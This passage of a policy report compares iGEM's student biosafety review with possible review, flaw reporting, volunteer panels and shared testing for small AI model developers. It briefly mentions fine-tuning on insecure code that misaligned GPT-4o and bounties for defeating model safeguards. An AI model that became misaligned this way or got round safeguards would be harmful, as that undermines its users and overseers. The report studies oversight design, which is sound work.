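Student biologists already get the kind of early outside opinion that CalCompute could one day offer AI researchers. In the yearly International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), teams made up mostly of university and high-school students engineer organisms to solve practical problems. iGEM reviews every project for safety while the work is going on. The competition grew out of a 2003 course in which students designed DNA to make cells blink, according to *Meeting report*. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, reports that 4,600 students in 400 teams from nearly 50 countries took part in 2025.

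### The list, the forms and the committee

iGEM's *White List* (2021) sets out what teams may use without asking. Most other things need a "Check-In", which is approval in advance, and some are banned. The table combines the list with iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2021). Risk Groups are a standard scale for microbes, from 1 (unlikely to make a healthy person ill) to 4 (causes serious disease that doctors often can't treat).

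| | No approval needed | Approval needed first | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Listed ones, such as baker's yeast and harmless laboratory *E. coli* | Anything not listed | Risk Groups 3 and 4 |
| Genetic parts | Listed kinds, including most parts in iGEM's own registry | Anything not listed, and dangerous categories such as toxins | Parts from Risk Group 4 organisms |
| Activities | Anything not listed | Ten listed kinds, such as making a vaccine ineffective | Release outside the laboratory, including tests on people |

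A team needs approval to use any organism or part that is not on iGEM's approved list, but it may carry out any activity that iGEM has not listed as restricted. An unfamiliar technique therefore does not get the automatic review that an unfamiliar microbe does.

Every team also fills in a safety form about the risks of its project and what it has done about them. In 2021, teams had to submit a first version by June 25 and a final one, signed by a supervising researcher, by October 1, according to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021). iGEM encourages the students to fill in the form themselves.

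Paid reviewers do the routine work, as *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* explains. One company runs software that looks for hazardous genetic parts. Another has certified safety professionals read every project twice, once when most teams are about to start laboratory work and again when most have finished. A volunteer committee handles serious concerns. iGEM (2017) named 23 members, including staff of government agencies in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their approval only lets a team take part. It doesn't certify that the project is safe or legal, and the team must still meet its university's requirements and obey its country's laws.

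Within the competition, though, the committee has a binding veto, and iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019) give it the final decision on safety. A team that skips a Check-In, misses a deadline or takes its organism out of the laboratory risks immediate disqualification. iGEM can also report a team to its university. Good safety work counts towards medals and can win a special award.

### What the review has caught and missed

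The rules and published case studies don't give the number of requests the committee receives or refuses, or the number of teams it has disqualified. The closest figures come from iGEM's history of its safety programme. In 2013, 10 percent of teams reported engineering a Risk Group 2 organism, and the rest kept to Risk Group 1. This suggests how many projects needed closer review, but not how many raised concerns among the reviewers.

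In one 2018 case, a European team wanted to make harmless bacteria secrete useful proteins by using genes that help *Salmonella* infect people. The team named one kind of *Salmonella* in its messages and another on its form, and only one of the two was on an export-control list. The committee asked about the discrepancy, searched the literature and consulted Canadian officials, because the supplier was in Canada. It approved the work once it was satisfied with the precautions. The team then bought the genes inside the EU, so the export question was never resolved.

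Another 2018 team, from Bielefeld in Germany, planned to make bacteria that would digest electronic waste. The students themselves realised that someone could use the bacteria to damage working electronics, so they switched to capturing metal from mine water. The original project involved no pathogen, so a reviewer working from a list of pathogens could easily have missed the problem. The students knew about misuse because earlier teams at their university had worked on it.

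The best-documented failure is from 2016, when a University of Minnesota team tried to build a gene drive in yeast. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual share of offspring, so it can spread through a whole wild population. iGEM found out only when the students arrived to present their work. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, explain that the outside professional who read the team's form had not flagged it, and the university's biosafety office didn't know about the project. The screening looked for pathogens and invasive species, and the team had used neither. iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives a year earlier but thought it had several years to write a policy. The students' project came 11 months after the key publication on gene drives in yeast.

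The Minnesota drive didn't work, and leading researchers didn't think the project was dangerous. The committee drafted a policy during the same event and published it in February 2017. Teams now need a special exception for a gene drive and must first discuss their plans with a gene-drive researcher and a current or former regulator. Three teams declared gene-drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none of them was building a gene drive. It then clarified the definition, and no more teams had declared one by the time Millett and colleagues wrote.

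This could mean that the policy steers students towards safer projects, or that the paperwork puts them off, and Millett and colleagues consider both likely. It could also mean that some teams don't declare. iGEM knows that many teams are unaware of its rules or don't follow them. Nobody has compared iGEM with a similar competition that has no review, and people who help run the programme wrote most of the accounts of it. None of these accounts describes a project that the committee stopped outright.

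Better evidence exists on whether reviewers agree with each other. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave four past iGEM projects to 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. On average, two experienced reviewers who read the same project agreed on whether to endorse about 60 percent of eight possible measures, such as extra training or stopping the project. That is close to chance, because these reviewers endorsed about 30 percent of the measures, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 58 percent (0.3² + 0.7²).

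One project used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and two of the eight experts who assessed it would have stopped it. If a university picked five such experts at random for a panel, there would be a 24 percent chance that none of them would have stopped the project ((1 − 2/8)⁵). Real committees probably agree more often, because the experts in the study worked alone and couldn't question the team, and Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects. The students rated each project's risk before and after answering a long set of questions adapted from government guidance, and on average their ratings did not change. Filling in a form may therefore do little by itself to change how people judge a risk.

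### Why fine-tuning is harder to review

iGEM can enforce its rules because students want to compete. They get a kit of genetic parts, access to DNA synthesis and a chance to present their work in Paris, and they lose their place if they break the rules. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home has not entered anything and cannot be disqualified. An AI hackathon could copy iGEM's forms almost unchanged, and so could a company that lends computing to hobbyists, as Google did for both copies of GPT-2. They would reach only the people who wanted the prize or the hardware. But iGEM has never caught people who set out to do harm either, since they have no reason to enter. It mostly helps well-meaning students avoid mistakes, and many small AI teams need the same help.

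iGEM could also build its list on Risk Groups that biologists had already worked out. AI has no equivalent scale. A first attempt might allow fine-tuning on translations or customer-service records, and require approval for training on viral genomes or working cyberattacks, or for restoring something the original developer had removed. Such a list would catch the professor's industrial-control model from earlier sections. It would probably have missed the insecure-code training that misaligned GPT-4o, just as iGEM's screening missed the gene drive. The list of permitted models would also age quickly. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* is much the same every year, but people keep finding new ways to get more out of an old model.

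If most AI models could be cleared automatically, paying for reviews would be easier than finding qualified reviewers. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave iGEM $520,000 over three years, including $150,000 a year for one safety employee. Divided among 400 teams, that salary is $375 a team, without counting the commercial reviewers or the volunteers' time. At the same rate, reviewing the roughly 2,700 models a day that Hugging Face was adding in 2025 would cost about $1 million a day. If a list cleared 99 percent of them automatically, reviewing the rest would cost about $3.7 million a year, which a few large AI companies could easily pay. But that would still leave 27 models a day for qualified people to review, and Millett and colleagues already doubt that expert consultation can scale for gene drives, which far fewer people work on than on AI models.

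The biggest difference is that an iGEM team has to rely on a supervisor, laboratory staff and suppliers, any of whom may ask questions. A hobbyist with a model on a home computer may deal with nobody until the upload. Members of one industry group, who already screen their orders, make about 80 percent of the synthetic DNA that researchers need. The team that wanted *Salmonella* genes had to satisfy its university's biosafety committee as well as iGEM, and had to consider export rules. Reviewers of AI projects would also have less time. iGEM's form is due months before the final event, but a small fine-tuning run can finish in an afternoon, before anyone could read a form about it.

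iGEM also does not have to decide whether an engineered organism is safe to release, because it bans release during the competition, and a team can destroy its cultures afterwards. For many small AI teams, the purpose of the project is to release the weights, so a reviewer would have to decide whether release is safe.

### Reporting flaws in models

Even if few people can be made to submit a plan, outsiders can still look for problems in finished models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) want the AI field to copy software security, where researchers who find a weakness report it to the company and often get a reward. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect people who test in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects. Reports need to be shared because a trick that defeats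 one model's safeguards often works on others.

Academics and hobbyists would use such a channel to send reports, and small developers would receive them. Testers of closed models need the legal protection most, because a company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. People who test an open-weight model on their own computers face much less risk. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous advice. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes, published standard wording that AI developers can use to promise not to take legal action. The wording protects testers only if the developer adopts it.

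OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders for defeating their models' safeguards, though some of these programmes were open only to selected testers. The trial most relevant to small teams took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified changing the model's documentation, and the people who submitted those reports received cash.

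Large developers can pay for their own programmes, but a shared centre would need money from a government or a charity, and such funding can be fragile. The worldwide catalogue of software vulnerabilities nearly lost its US government contract in April 2025, before a last-minute extension. The centre would influence developers mostly through publicity. The developer of an open model can't make anyone switch to a fixed version, but reports of flaws would still help it with its next model, and other teams could avoid building on a flawed one.

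### Volunteer panels

A volunteer panel could advise small teams before they release a model. Its likely users are people like Connor Leahy, who had to ask for objections publicly online, and academics whose ethics boards don't consider misuse. The panel would need at least one paid organiser, perhaps at the $150,000 a year that iGEM budgeted. A university or charity could host it.

No such panel seems to be open to any small team as of December 2026. The closest examples, Stanford's funding review and the NeurIPS ethics review, cover only people seeking a grant or publication. An independent panel would have no leverage of its own, but Hugging Face could give it some by showing a badge on models the panel had reviewed, or by asking it about uploads that looked worrying. iGEM let the Bielefeld students award a badge to teams that worked through the students' slides on misuse and checked their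 own projects. A badge is a small reward, but it costs almost nothing and might appeal to startups with cautious customers.

Greene and colleagues' results are a reason not to put too much weight on a panel's opinion. AI reviewers have less experience than biologists, so they might disagree even more. Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members write down their views privately and share them before any discussion, so that a confident speaker doesn't sway everyone else. They also suggest making standing rules from the points members agree on. An AI panel that gave the same advice about every model trained on viral data could publish that advice and save its time for harder cases.

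### Shared testing

Many small teams need measurements more than they need opinions. A shared service could take a team's model weights and run the before-and-after comparison suggested in the section on Inkling. Computing for small models is cheap, and hundreds of teams could share the much larger cost of expert labour.

Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in 2024 and keeps about half the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. The EU helps fund testing facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, mainly for smaller companies. But none of these would be much help to a student worried about a biology model. Inspect still needs someone who can choose the tests and interpret the results,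 AILuminate mostly measures whether a model gives unacceptable answers, and the European facilities test products for particular industries.

Governments are the natural funders, since they have their own weapons experts, though model hosts and cloud companies could contribute too. The service could not stop a release, but an honest team would find a bad result hard to ignore, and a funder or customer could ask to see it. Careless teams would not apply. Some honest teams might stay away too, if they feared that a bad result would make them liable if they released the model anyway, so the service should probably promise to keep all but the most serious findings confidential.

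### When reviewers spread the danger

All three mechanisms require someone to describe how a model could do harm, and that description can itself be dangerous. In 2017 an iGEM team from the University of Lethbridge in Canada tested whether DNA suppliers would recognise hazardous genes rewritten in an altered genetic code. Five companies agreed to check, and none recognised the genes. The students told the suppliers' industry group and worked with it on improvements, which is how flaw reporting should work. But iGEM teams also describe their projects on public websites, so other people could learn of the gap.

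Open-weight models make this problem worse. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, assuming that most users will have the fix by then. That assumption fails for downloaded models, so a published method for getting dangerous help from one will keep working. Even publishing test scores carries some risk. A public ranking of open models by how much they know about pathogens would help developers choose a safe one to build on, but it would also help an attacker choose which one to download.

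Reviewers can reduce the risk by sharing less. A testing service can tell a team its score without revealing the questions, and a reporting centre can publish the type of flaw but send the working example only to developers who can act on it. A panel can decide separately whether the work should go ahead and whether it should be published. In Greene and colleagues' study, experts and students wanted a plan for communicating the results in 58 of 100 assessments, and wanted to stop the project in only 11. The team behind the insect project had consulted iGEM about such a plan. An AI panel could ask a team to publish its paper but hold back the weights or the most sensitive training data. Most researchers would find this easier to accept than giving up the project.
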